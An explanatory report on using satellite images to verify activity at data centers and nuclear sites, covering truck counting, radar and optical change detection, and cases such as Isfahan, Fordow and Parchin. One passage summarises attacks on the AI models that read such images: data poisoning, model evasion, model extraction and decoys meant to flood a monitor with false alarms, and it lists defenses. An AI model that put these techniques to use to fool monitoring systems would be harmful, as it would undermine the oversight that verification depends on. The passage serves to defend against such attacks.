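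Buying from operators in several countries is only a partial remedy. During the war, journalists turned to Airbus, South Korean suppliers and the free Sentinel satellites, but these substitutes were not equivalent. The investigative group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar to map probable war damage. MiGFlug dates the map to 7 April, three days after Planet's announcement. Sentinel-1 can reveal a destroyed building, but its pixels are far too coarse to identify a truck at a loading dock. Airbus would not discuss its policy on images of the region.

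Competition between countries also weakens the case for withholding images. A US law bars American companies from distributing images of Israel that are finer than those available from foreign suppliers. According to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, the government lowered the resulting limit from 2 meters to 0.4 meters once it accepted that a dozen companies in eight countries were offering sharper images. If a verifying body had contracts in, say, the United States, France, South Korea and China, no single government could easily cut off its supply of images, though allied governments might all restrict images together in a crisis.

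States can also secure their own supply of images. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that Germany has bought exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity, with the data platform on European servers. That protects Germany from competing customers, but perhaps less from the US government, since Planet is an American company. Large powers can use their own reconnaissance satellites, but other parties will find those images harder to check, because a state may refuse to publish its best ones for fear of revealing what its satellites can do.

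### Forged images and misled software

A satellite image may be fake. An accuser could fabricate a row of trucks at a rival's data center, and someone hiding a removal could circulate a fake picture of a quiet loading dock. The Verge's *Deepfake geography* reports that Bo Zhao and colleagues at the University of Washington generated artificial satellite images to show that people should not assume such pictures are reliable.

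Washington Post reporters dealt with a version of this problem in 2026, when Iran published satellite images of damage to American bases and the newest Planet images were unavailable. They overlaid the Iranian images on older high-resolution Planet images and on recent, coarser ones from Copernicus, the European program that runs the Sentinel satellites. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the comparisons suggested the Iranian images were genuine. The reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures in the Planet archive that were missing from the Iranian release, so genuine images can still give an incomplete account.

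Digital signatures would make altered satellite images easier to catch. The operator computes a short fingerprint of the original file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the file, and changing even one pixel makes the check fail. Verifiers could require signed originals with the time and viewing angle, instead of the cropped pictures in press releases. But a signature only proves that the file has not changed since the operator signed it. If a government forced an operator to sign a false image, the signature would be valid, so any serious accusation would still need a second image from an unrelated company.

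The software that reads the images can also be attacked. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes four kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. In model evasion, small changes to an image or an object cause a trained model to misread it. Data inference exposes the training data, which could reveal what the watchers know. In model extraction, an attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its outputs to build a working copy. Decoys could also set off enough false alarms to overwhelm a monitoring system, although the article presents this as a theoretical possibility.

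Experiments support part of this concern. Researchers from two Chinese universities found that AI models for satellite images are prone to errors and highly vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, according to The Debrief's *AI blind spot*. Neither article describes a test on data centers or a case of a state fooling an arms control monitor this way.

The risk may be easier to contain when monitoring known sites than when searching a whole country. Jingjie He argues that organizations often lack the staff to examine all their images by hand. Daily images of 500 declared sites would total about 182,500 a year. If an analyst needed five minutes for each, the work would take roughly 15,000 hours a year, or eight or nine full-time people. A treaty organization could afford that staff and use software only to set priorities. Searching every industrial area in a large country for an undeclared site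 would probably be impossible without automation.

Jingjie He's proposed defenses include strictly controlling training data and models, making models more robust, better monitoring the systems in use, and sharing knowledge of threats. For data centers, comparing optical images with radar would also help, because a pattern that confuses an optical model might not affect a radar echo. People can check every alarm the software raises, but to find the trucks it misses, they would also have to examine a random sample of the images in which it found nothing.

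## Counting and identifying trucks

An analyst who finds a truck in a satellite image starts by measuring it. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, an articulated truck is easy to tell from a delivery van, which is less than half as long. The gap between the cab and the trailer helps distinguish a truck from a bus or a shipping container on the ground. A trailer parked without its cab looks much like a container and may stand in a yard for days, so the analyst should count it separately from the trucks that come and go.

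The shadow gives the height. On flat ground, an object's height is

h = s × tan(a)

where s is the length of its shadow and a is the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a box trailer 4 meters high casts a 4-meter shadow, about 13 pixels long. The deck of an empty flatbed, at roughly 1.5 meters, casts one of five pixels, so the analyst can often tell whether a flatbed has a tall load. A closed trailer casts the same shadow full or empty. The method also fails when a building shades the truck, or when trucks park side by side and each shadow falls on the next vehicle.

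### Software that finds vehicles

A person can count the trucks at one loading dock in minutes, but counting them in a year of images from hundreds of sites requires a staff of analysts or an object detector. Developers train a detector on images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labeled its type. To search a new image, the software cuts it into tiles, proposes boxes that may contain a vehicle, and gives each box a type and a confidence score. It then discards boxes that score below a cutoff or overlap a higher-scoring box. With a lower cutoff, the detector finds more of the trucks but also mistakes more containers and rooftop machinery for trucks.

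Researchers describe this trade-off using precision, the share of detections that are real vehicles, and recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two over all possible cutoffs, and a score of 100 percent would mean that the detector found every vehicle with no false alarms.

*Learning RoI Transformer for Oriented Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2019) reported an average precision of about 74 percent for large vehicles, a class that includes trucks and buses. Its detector draws boxes that rotate to match each object. This helps at a loading dock, where upright boxes around diagonally parked trucks would overlap heavily and the software might discard a real truck as a duplicate.

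Telling one kind of truck from another is harder. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) presents satellite images at 30-centimeter resolution with about a million labeled objects in 60 classes, including several types of truck. The best of its basic detectors scored an average of only about 26 percent across the classes. Newer detectors score higher on both collections, but neither test measured performance at data centers, where canopies and dock shelters may cover part of a truck. A verifier would need to check a detector's counts against hand counts at the same site before relying on it.

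### Moving trucks in free images

Sentinel-2's free images are too coarse to show the shape of a truck, but a moving truck leaves a colored smear in them because the satellite's sensor records green about half a second after blue, and red about one second after. A truck travelling at 80 kilometers per hour covers 22 meters in that second, so its red image lies about two 10-meter pixels ahead of its blue one. Software can search roads for this pattern and use it to estimate the truck's direction and speed.

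In *Detecting Moving Trucks on Roads Using Sentinel-2 Data*, Fisser and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 2,500 labeled examples from around the world. Its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, had a mean of 0.74 and ranged from 0.36 in Kenya to 0.88 in Poland. They also compared the detections with counts from 26 roadside stations in Germany on a total of 390 dates. The two sets of counts correlated fairly well, at 0.82, but the satellite method counted too few trucks on 81 percent of the dates. Fisser and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for comparing relative traffic but not for exact counts.

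The method is nearly useless for monitoring a single data center. A parked truck leaves no smear, and one moving through a yard at 10 kilometers per hour travels less than a third of a pixel between the blue and red images. The approach road is only slightly better. Suppose 20 trucks a day each drive in and out along 5 kilometers of road at 80 kilometers per hour. Each trip takes under four minutes, so over a ten-hour working day an average of only 0.25 trucks are on the road at any moment. Sentinel-2 passes only about once every five days.

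### What counts as a busy day

To judge whether a truck count is unusual, an analyst needs an activity baseline, which is the normal level and variation of traffic, heat and building work at a site. For trucks, the analyst builds the baseline by counting them at the same docks and yards in many earlier images. Most optical satellites pass over a site at about the same local time, often in mid-morning, so a baseline built from their images provides no comparison for trucks that come at night.

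A count in one image also differs from the number of trucks in a day. If trucks arrive at a steady rate of λ per hour and each stays for W hours, the average number present is

N = λW

If images show an average of 2.5 trucks and each truck stays an hour, the site receives 25 visits in a ten-hour day. *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images* (Kaack, Chen and Morgan, 2019) makes a related conversion for roads, estimating average daily truck traffic from the number of trucks a detector counts in an image.

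Consider an invented data center campus where building work continues. An analyst has 120 clear images from the past year, with an average of 2.5 trucks in each. The Saturday images average 40 percent of the overall figure. Autumn counts run 20 percent above the yearly average, and afternoon counts run 25 percent below it. A new image, taken on a Saturday afternoon in October, shows five trucks. The expected number for such an afternoon is

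2.5 × 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9

If trucks arrived independently of one another, their counts would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random independent events, and the chance of seeing five or more would be 0.23 percent. An analyst who used the overall average of 2.5 without accounting for the date would have calculated 11 percent and probably not investigated further.

Trucks often arrive in groups, because one delivery may need several vehicles or a contractor may send them all at once. The analyst can measure this grouping in the older images by comparing the variance of the truck counts with their average. In a Poisson distribution the two are equal. If the variance here is about twice the average, the chance of five or more trucks is ten times higher under a negative binomial distribution, which allows for grouping, than under a Poisson distribution.

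| How the analyst judges the count | Expected trucks | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all images, independent arrivals | 2.5 | 11% |
| Adjusted for day, season and hour, independent arrivals | 0.9 | 0.23% |
| Adjusted for day, season and hour, bunched arrivals | 0.9 | 2.4% |

With daily images, an alarm that goes off by chance 2.4 percent of the time would produce about nine false alarms per site each year. At 0.23 percent, it would produce about one.

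The adjustments are uncertain. Only about 17 of the 120 images would fall on a Saturday, and they would show about 17 trucks in all, so the Saturday average could easily be off by a quarter. Multiplying the factors also assumes that autumn raises Saturday traffic by the same proportion as weekday traffic, and the analyst would have only four or five autumn Saturday images, too few to check this. In this example, five trucks on a Saturday would justify ordering another image but not making an accusation.

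### The parking lots of Wuhan

A controversial study shows how changes in the images can look like changes on the ground. In *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China indicates early disease activity in the Fall of 2019*, Nsoesie, Rader and colleagues (2020) counted cars in hospital parking lots to look for signs of COVID-19 before the first known cases in December 2019. They got 140 usable counts at six hospitals from 111 satellite images taken between January 2018 and April 2020. Five of the six hospitals had their highest relative parking lot volume in September or October 2019. Internet searches for cough and diarrhea had also risen. The researchers said they could not confirm that the virus had caused the increase.

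At Tianyou Hospital, the count rose from 171 cars in October 2018 to 285 a year later. Random variation in independent arrivals is very unlikely to produce such a large difference. But the count also depends on how much of the parking lot is visible to the satellite. BBC reporters, in *Fact-checking claims it might have started in August 2019* (2020), pointed out that tall buildings blocked parts of the lots in images released to the media, although the researchers had said they excluded images with tree cover or building shadows. Tianyou also had an underground garage, which satellites could not see into.

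A building of height h hides a strip of ground h × tan(θ) wide from a satellite looking down at an angle θ from the vertical. For a 40-meter tower, the strip is 7 meters wide at 10 degrees and 23 meters at 30 degrees. If buildings had hidden 40 percent of the cars at Tianyou in 2018, a lot holding 285 cars would have given a count of 171. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the count alone can't rule it out.

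The sample was also small. The 140 counts average about 23 per hospital over 28 months, or less than one a month. With so few images, it is hard to distinguish the effect of an outbreak from that of weekdays, holidays or the gradual growth in car ownership. The BBC noted that the researchers could have compared Wuhan with hospitals in other Chinese cities. It also questioned why they included a women's and children's hospital, since few children needed treatment for COVID-19. The researchers replied that the overall increase remained without that hospital.

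At a data center, the hidden strip could fall where the trucks park. A hall 20 meters high hides about 12 meters of ground behind it when the satellite views it from 30 degrees off the vertical. A 16-meter truck backed up to the far wall would be mostly hidden, but an image taken from the other side a week later would show all of it. The analyst can avoid this error by marking the hidden ground in each image and comparing only the docks that are visible in all of them. Comparing the site with similar data centers nearby would help the analyst recognize the effects of holidays and regional changes in traffic.

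### The truck at Isfahan

Identifying a single truck can matter more than counting many. On 9 June 2025, four days before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, an Airbus satellite photographed a flatbed truck carrying 18 blue containers at the southern entrance to the tunnels under the Isfahan nuclear complex. In March 2026, Diaz-Maurin argued in *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes* that the load was probably uranium enriched to 60 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. The newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which published the analysis, put the possible load at up to 540 kilograms, perhaps Iran's entire stock.

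The French newspaper Le Monde and the Bulletin investigated the image together. According to Lebanon24's Arabic account of their findings, *صور الأقمار الصناعيّة تفضح إيران... إلى أين نقلت اليورانيوم؟*, the truck was about 13 meters long and 2.6 meters wide. A smaller truck with a yellow crane stood behind it, along with three small vehicles, one of them a white car that seemed to be maneuvering.

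The position of the vehicles suggested a delivery. The flatbed faced the tunnel, so to leave with its load it would have had to reverse a long way along a narrow, winding road before turning around, which would be awkward with heavy cargo. The crane truck behind it suggested that a crew was about to unload.

The evidence for uranium is the containers, the place and the date. The containers resembled packages for radioactive material, which protect their contents from impact and heat and keep uranium separated so that it can't start a chain reaction. Iran International's *محمولهای مشکوک در مرکز هستهای اصفهان؛ اورانیومهای غنیشده کجاست؟*, a Persian summary of Le Monde's report, adds that each was just over a meter wide and that the truck had room for two to four more. The analysts inferred from the empty space that the crew had loaded all of a special cargo rather than filling the truck with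 ordinary goods.

A container that size covers only three or four pixels at the satellite's 30-centimeter resolution. Analysts can count such containers and see their color and outline, but can't read a label. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Uranium Containers* (2026) notes that Diaz-Maurin considered several possible container types, and the estimated load depends on the type.

Lebanon24 reports a calculation that 18 containers could hold up to 534 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or about 30 kilograms each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, had estimated Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms before the strikes, which would have filled only 15 of the containers. The whole stock could therefore have fitted on the truck, but the calculation does not show that the truck carried it.

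Diaz-Maurin and his colleagues considered other cargoes, including unenriched or low-enriched uranium, medical or industrial radioactive material, chemicals for making nuclear fuel, and building materials to reinforce the tunnels. They thought some of these would not need such heavy containers and others would not justify a move at such a tense time. They also thought a decoy was less likely because the timing suggested haste. This argument is weaker than the one about the truck's position, because anyone staging a decoy would also have wanted it in place before an attack. *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) reports that some of the analysts Le Monde consulted raised the possibility of deliberate signaling or deception.

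Other specialists were less convinced. David Albright, a former IAEA adviser, told Le Monde that the image at least showed something going into the tunnels just before the war. In The New York Times' *Where Is Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium?* (2026), Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the load might have been other chemicals used to process uranium. Even if the load was uranium, the image does not show where the truck came from.

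The IAEA could not determine what the truck was carrying, because Iran refused its repeated requests to enter the tunnels. According to *Location of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Uncertain* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, the agency said it had verified at least 408 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the Isfahan tunnels a few days before the war. The truck could have brought that uranium if inspectors saw it there after 9 June, but was probably carrying something else if they saw it earlier. However, The Jerusalem Post describes a later IAEA report as the first to give a location for any 60 percent uranium, so in June the agency may have confirmed the amount without saying where it was.

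That later report placed some of the uranium underground at Isfahan but could not give the stock's current size or location. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency believed just over 200 kilograms was there, according to a Reuters report listed in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, quotes him as saying "more than half", which would be at least 220 kilograms. Either figure fits poorly with the idea that one truck moved the entire stock to Isfahan.

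PISM also takes Grossi's remarks as confirmation that no highly enriched uranium had left Iran's three main nuclear sites. The IAEA had held that view since at least November 2025, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) notes that, without access, the agency was relying on satellite images. *Still Missing* (fissionstack, 2026) quotes the agency as calling verification of the stock "long overdue". Nine months after the strikes, inspectors still had not been able to look inside a particular tunnel, even though an unusually informative image had given them good reason to.

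### Sixteen trucks at Fordow

This Is Beirut's *Satellite Images Show Unusual Activity at Fordow Days Before US Attack* (2025) describes truck movements at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain. Images from Maxar, now called Vantor, showed 16 cargo trucks on the road to the tunnel entrance on 19 June 2025, ten days after the Isfahan image. By the next day most of them had moved about a kilometer northwest, and more trucks and several bulldozers stood near the entrance. The United States bombed the plant on 22 June.

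Observers disagreed about what the trucks in the images were doing. Solomon (2025), writing in The Free Press, reported that they had entered the complex and carried unidentified equipment to another location. In OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran’s nuclear program* (2025), Albright and Jeffrey Lewis, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute, said crews appeared to be using the trucks at Fordow and Isfahan to seal tunnels, possibly in expectation of an attack. President Trump said the vehicles belonged to concrete workers and that nothing had left the site.

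The evidence favors sealing as the main activity. Bulldozers are useful for burying an entrance but not for carrying out equipment. The War Zone's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) describes similar vehicles at Isfahan on 20 June and buried tunnel entrances there after the strikes. Lewis had seen trucks and heavy machines covering those entrances with dirt before the strikes. The number of trucks also fits hauling earth or concrete better than hauling uranium, since one truck could have carried the entire highly enriched stock.

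None of this rules out a smaller removal. A crew could have taken something out before closing the tunnel, and 16 trucks could have carried a lot of other equipment. Iran International's *Iran did not remove 60% enriched uranium from struck nuclear sites* (2025) reported in July that an unnamed senior Israeli official had told Reuters that Iran did not move its enriched stock before the American strikes. The official gave no public evidence for this.

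An ordinary truck count would have correctly flagged Fordow as unusual, but an analyst could not have used it to determine whether Iran was emptying the plant or protecting what was inside. Analysts learned more by looking at the other machines there and at the ground afterwards.

### Applying this to data centers

Almost none of the clues at Isfahan would be available at a data center. Server racks travel in closed trailers that look like those bringing furniture or spare parts. Crews can load the racks indoors without a crane, and drivers back up to a dock for both deliveries and collections. The Isfahan analysts could also compare the capacity of 18 visible containers with a known stock, whereas a closed trailer could hold 20 tonnes of almost anything. Analysts can misread even equipment they can see, as American analysts did with trucks in Iraq before the 2003 war.

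Counting trucks may work better than identifying them if the owner hurries. Moving 100,000 H100-equivalents in Nvidia's Blackwell racks would take 40 truckloads. If the owner moves 20 loads a day over a weekend, and each truck spends an hour outside during a ten-hour working day, the formula N = λW gives two extra trucks in each daytime image. A weekend image of the invented campus normally shows about one truck, so two clear images would show about six trucks in total instead of two. Ordinary traffic would produce six or more less than 2 percent of the time if trucks arrived independently, and about 6 percent of the time if they bunched as in the earlier example.

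If the owner spreads the same 40 loads over two weeks, the loads add an average of only 0.3 trucks to each image. Fourteen clear daily images would show about 39 trucks instead of the usual 35. Ordinary traffic would reach that total more than a quarter of the time, so the count would not look suspicious to an analyst.

The result also depends on how busy the site normally is. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a very large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, though it regards vehicles alone as weak evidence. This suggests that heavy truck traffic is not typical of a finished data center. If a quiet site normally had three truck visits a day, the slow removal would roughly double the two-week total, from about four trucks to eight. Normal traffic alone would produce eight or more about 6 percent of the time, so that total might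 justify a closer look.

Many of the largest sites are busy. At Colossus in Memphis, an image from October 2025 showed what were probably mobile containers in an unpaved lot beside the working data center, which the Federation of American Scientists took as a sign that construction or upgrades might still be under way. Trucks serving that kind of work would raise the baseline count for months or years. An analyst could count only the trucks at the docks of the finished halls, but would then miss any servers the owner sent out through the construction yard.

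## Changes to buildings and ground

A truck that leaves between two satellite passes appears in neither image, but its tires may mark loose ground for days. Changes to buildings last longer. If a crew cuts an opening in a wall or puts a canopy over a loading dock, an image taken a week later can still show it, so the satellite doesn't have to pass during the work. Analysts look for these changes by comparing images of the same place from different dates.

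### Comparing optical images

The analyst first aligns the two images so that each pixel covers the same piece of ground in both. If the alignment is off by one pixel, every edge between a white roof and dark asphalt looks like a change. Tall buildings also seem to lean away from a satellite that views them at an angle. Two satellites that view a 20-meter-tall hall from opposite sides, each 15 degrees off the vertical, record its roof in positions about 11 meters apart, even when the ground lines up. Software can correct the lean if it has the buildings' heights.

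Next, the analyst corrects for differences in light, using surfaces that probably haven't changed, such as an old road and an old roof. If their brightness values are 100 and 400 in the first image but 80 and 320 in the second, multiplying the second image by 1.25 makes the two comparable. This doesn't remove shadows. A 20-meter hall casts a shadow of about 43 meters when the sun is 25 degrees above the horizon and 9 meters at 65 degrees, so a loading yard may be dark in January and bright in June. Comparing a January image with one from the previous January is safer.

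The software then subtracts one image from the other and marks the pixels where the difference is unusually large. One square kilometer at a resolution of 50 centimeters contains 4 million pixels. If ordinary variation followed a normal distribution, a cutoff of three standard deviations would mark about 10,800 of them by chance. Chance errors are mostly scattered, so the software can discard isolated pixels and keep clusters the size of a vehicle or a piece of equipment.

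Finally, a person examines each cluster and decides what it is, because many real changes are irrelevant. GTA's *Placer Mining Detection*, an unsigned paper about finding mines in Mongolia, lists unmelted snow, missed cloud shadows and fields harvested on different dates among the false alarms of a simple comparison. Its method is to look for changes that persist and that radar confirms. Both tests would also be useful at a data center, where a new roof would still be there after any snow had melted.

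Camouflage can defeat the whole procedure. In MERIP's *Mapping Destruction* (2026), the geographer Jamon Van Den Hoek explains that optical analysis depends on differences in color, including colors outside human vision, and that finer resolution does not help if objects match their surroundings. A white canopy against a white data hall would be hard to see from directly above, although its shadow might reveal it.

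### Comparing radar images

Radar can reveal disturbances too slight to see in an optical image. Each pixel of a radar image records the strength of the echo and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo returned. The wavelength is only a few centimeters, so small changes in the distance to the ground shift the phase. The echo from a pixel of gravel is the sum of the echoes from many stones, and a second image from the same position records nearly the same sum unless the stones have been disturbed.

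Coherent change detection measures how well the two images match. For a small window of pixels, the coherence is

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

where s₁ and s₂ are complex numbers holding the strength and phase of the same pixel in the first and second image, the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, and each sum runs over the window. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a window has four pixels with equally strong echoes. If the phase has shifted by 40 degrees in all four, the terms in the top sum point in the same direction and γ is 1. A uniform shift can happen when the whole surface sinks slightly. If the shifts are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the terms cancel and γ is 0. Coherence therefore falls when parts of the surface move in different ways, such as when a tire pushes gravel aside or an excavator turns over soil.

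Very small movements are enough. If each stone moves a random distance toward or away from the satellite, with a standard deviation of σ, the coherence falls to about

γ = exp(−8π²σ²/λ²)

where λ is the radar's wavelength. For movements of 3 millimeters, the result is about 0.48 at the 3.1-centimeter wavelength of Iceye's satellites and 0.79 at the 5.5 centimeters of Sentinel-1. For movements of 1 centimeter, it is below 0.1 at either wavelength.

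The disturbed area also has to fill enough of the window to lower the coherence noticeably. A window of 20 Sentinel-1 pixels, each 5 by 20 meters, covers 2,000 square meters. One truck crossing 50 meters of gravel might disturb 60 square meters, or 3 percent of the window, which would hardly lower the coherence. A 25-pixel window in Iceye's finest images covers less than 2 square meters, so a tire track could fill much of it. Sentinel-1's free images are therefore better suited to finding excavation or heavily used dirt roads than single trucks.

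The satellite also has to return to almost exactly the same position, because a different viewing angle changes how the echoes add up. ICEYE's *What Daily Coherent Ground Track Repeat Showed us at Mantoverde Copper Mine*, a vendor's page, describes a satellite that flies the same path every day and whose coherence maps show vehicle tracks. Daily comparisons could date a disturbance to within a day, rather than the 6 or 12 days possible with Sentinel-1.

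This method is hard to use at data centers because owners usually pave their truck routes. Tires don't move asphalt, so trucks leave no disturbance to measure after they drive away. Random noise also lowers the coherence of the weak echoes from smooth asphalt. If the echo is only as strong as the noise in each image, coherence can't rise much above 0.5 even when nothing has changed.

Wind moves the leaves of grass and trees by centimeters, so their coherence is low in almost every comparison. Rain changes the moisture in soil and can lower coherence across a whole image. If the ground around a data center falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after a storm, a value of 0.5 in its gravel yard is little evidence of activity there. Tall structures and slopes can also mislead analysts. NV5 Geospatial's *Monitoring Changes at a Mine Site Using Capella Data and ENVI SARscape* attributes streaks along the mine's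 pits to the viewing angle and the slope, not to real changes.

*Monitoring of Construction Activity by Change Detection on SAR Time Series* (Villamil Lopez and Stilla, 2022) presents a method that avoids some of these limits. It looks for the strong point-like echoes of man-made objects and reports when they appear or disappear, ignoring changes in vegetation. For a paved yard this seems more useful than coherence, since a generator's echoes should disappear when it is removed.

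Kavats, Khramov and Sergieieva, in *Open-pit mining activity and stability area mapping in the Pyhäsalmi Mine*, used a series of Sentinel-1 coherence maps to calculate how often each part of a mine changed. A similar map of a data center would show which yards construction crews constantly disturb and which are normally quiet. Fresh tracks would stand out only in the quiet ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of either method at a data center.

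### Pickaxe Mountain

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, used radar and optical images to study Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex about 2 kilometers south of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. According to Financial News' *Surge in construction activity at Iran's 'Pickaxe Mountain'* (2026), the analysts used six years of radar change detection and changes in Sentinel-2 images, along with a high-resolution Airbus image from 9 July 2026 and one taken by the satellite company Satellogic on 9 August.

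*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction in 2026 than at any earlier time in the site's history. The analysts identified three phases of activity at five places and on the roads between them. They concluded that crews had moved from excavation to probable construction inside the mountain while still reinforcing the outside. In 2026 crews raised and hardened the tunnel entrances, paved the internal roads, and flattened or removed excavated rock.

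A long series of radar images can date ground disturbances through cloud and darkness, but analysts can't easily use it to tell a paving crew from an excavator. A sharp optical image can show the paved road and the raised entrance, but two such images show little of what happened in the previous six years. Paving may also make the site harder to monitor, since trucks on the new surface will no longer disturb the ground.

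Even with the combined images, the analysts could neither confirm nor refute a reported Israeli intelligence claim that Iran had moved centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into the mountain in the fall of 2025. They thought the plant could not yet enrich uranium, because construction was continuing, internal security had not increased, and they saw no vehicles or equipment unrelated to construction. But a few trucks carrying centrifuges could have arrived between images or looked like construction traffic.

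Iran has not let inspectors determine the purpose of the Pickaxe Mountain complex. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that Iranian officials have described it as a place to manufacture centrifuges. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that satellite images are not enough to determine what is happening there and has called for the IAEA to verify the site's purpose (NDTV, *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026), but Iran never arranged the visit.

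Analysts have disagreed even about the pace of construction. In an earlier study, CSIS compared images from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and concluded that Iran had stepped up its work. It cited a new wall around the site and tunnel entrances that crews had extended and were covering with gravel and sand. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, also saw security improvements, but described the work as in line with activity before the June war, with no expansion or acceleration.

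Two images can show that somebody built a wall between June and September, but telling whether crews were working faster than usual requires a baseline. The 2026 study had six years of data, which makes its claim about that year much stronger but does not settle who was right about the summer of 2025.

Identifying a new site's purpose from its construction is even harder. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes another mountain complex, near Behjatabad, where analysts traced visible building work back to December 2025 and a new road to January 2026. One analyst thought the tunnel entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases but said it was too early to be sure. The construction dates are fairly clear, but the site's purpose was still unknown in November 2026.

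### Sites altered before inspectors could examine them

**Yongbyon, 1992–93.** North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Laboratory analysis of samples from its Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. Waste from the separation could have shown how much plutonium North Korea really had, and American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that might hold it.

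The images showed that crews had covered the older waste site with soil and planted over it. The other site was a building with two floors. Images taken during its construction showed the lower floor before crews piled earth around it, and trenches running toward the plant where North Korea separated plutonium. When inspectors visited in September 1992, they saw a single-story building, and their hosts denied that it had a basement.

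The IAEA requested a special inspection of both places in February 1993. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unrelated to its nuclear program, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement on 1 April. The images supported the demand for access, but inspectors never took samples at the two sites, so the images did not lead to a measurement of the missing plutonium. The images were useful because a satellite had photographed the building before crews buried its lower floor, whereas an analyst who began watching in 1993 would have seen an ordinary one-story building.

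Images of the Lavizan-Shian site in Tehran showed a group of buildings in August 2003. By March 2004, crews had demolished them and scraped away soil. The site had housed the Physics Research Center, an organization linked to Iran's defense ministry.

Iran explained that the ministry had lost a dispute with the city of Tehran and had to return the land, and gave the IAEA documents about the dispute. Inspectors visited in June 2004 and took soil and plant samples. In November, the agency told its board that the samples contained no evidence of nuclear material, but that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect. With the buildings gone, the agency could not verify what people had done there.

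The land dispute may well have been real, since an owner can have a legal reason to clear a site and still benefit from destroying evidence. In 2020 the IAEA decided that another visit would have no value for verification because the site had already been cleaned and leveled. In May 2025, more than 20 years after the demolition, it relied on information from other sources to conclude that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at Lavizan-Shian in 2003.

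**Parchin, 2012–15.** The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder at its Parchin military complex in 2000 to contain test explosions related to nuclear weapons. In an August 2012 report, the agency said that satellite images from February 2005 to January 2012 showed virtually no activity around the building reported to house the cylinder. Soon after the agency asked for access in early 2012, crews began demolishing nearby structures and removing earth. They also covered the building and later spread asphalt over much of the area.

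The work continued into 2015. Ynetnews' *IAEA* describes the agency's August report of vehicles, equipment, probable construction materials and what appeared to be a small extension to a building. Iran denied any nuclear activity and said the work at the site was road construction, according to Press TV (2015).

The head of the IAEA finally entered the building on 20 September 2015. SIPRI (2016) quotes the agency's statement that he and a colleague found signs of recent renovation and no equipment. In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) said new images from several suppliers supported earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000. Iran had disputed this with its own aerial photograph. Samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

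Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency rejected this, partly because its samples contained no trace of those chemicals. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* objects that sealed drums might leave no residue and that the agency had designed its sampling to find nuclear particles. This is a fair criticism of the agency's reasoning about the samples, but it doesn't explain the years of work on the site.

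The assessment established that the cylinder was not in the building in 2015. It did not prove beyond dispute that the cylinder had ever been there, or establish when it was removed. The agency also concluded that Iran's activities since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" effective verification, according to the text reproduced in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The long quiet period before the request is the best evidence that the work was a response to it. If crews had been building there every year since 2005, the same changes would have been much less suspicious.

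**Natanz and Isfahan, 2025–26.** Iran built roofs over two bombed buildings while inspectors had no access to either site. CBS News' *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites as tensions rise* (2026) used Planet images to follow the work. Crews roofed an enrichment building at Natanz in December 2025 and completed a similar roof at Isfahan in early January 2026.

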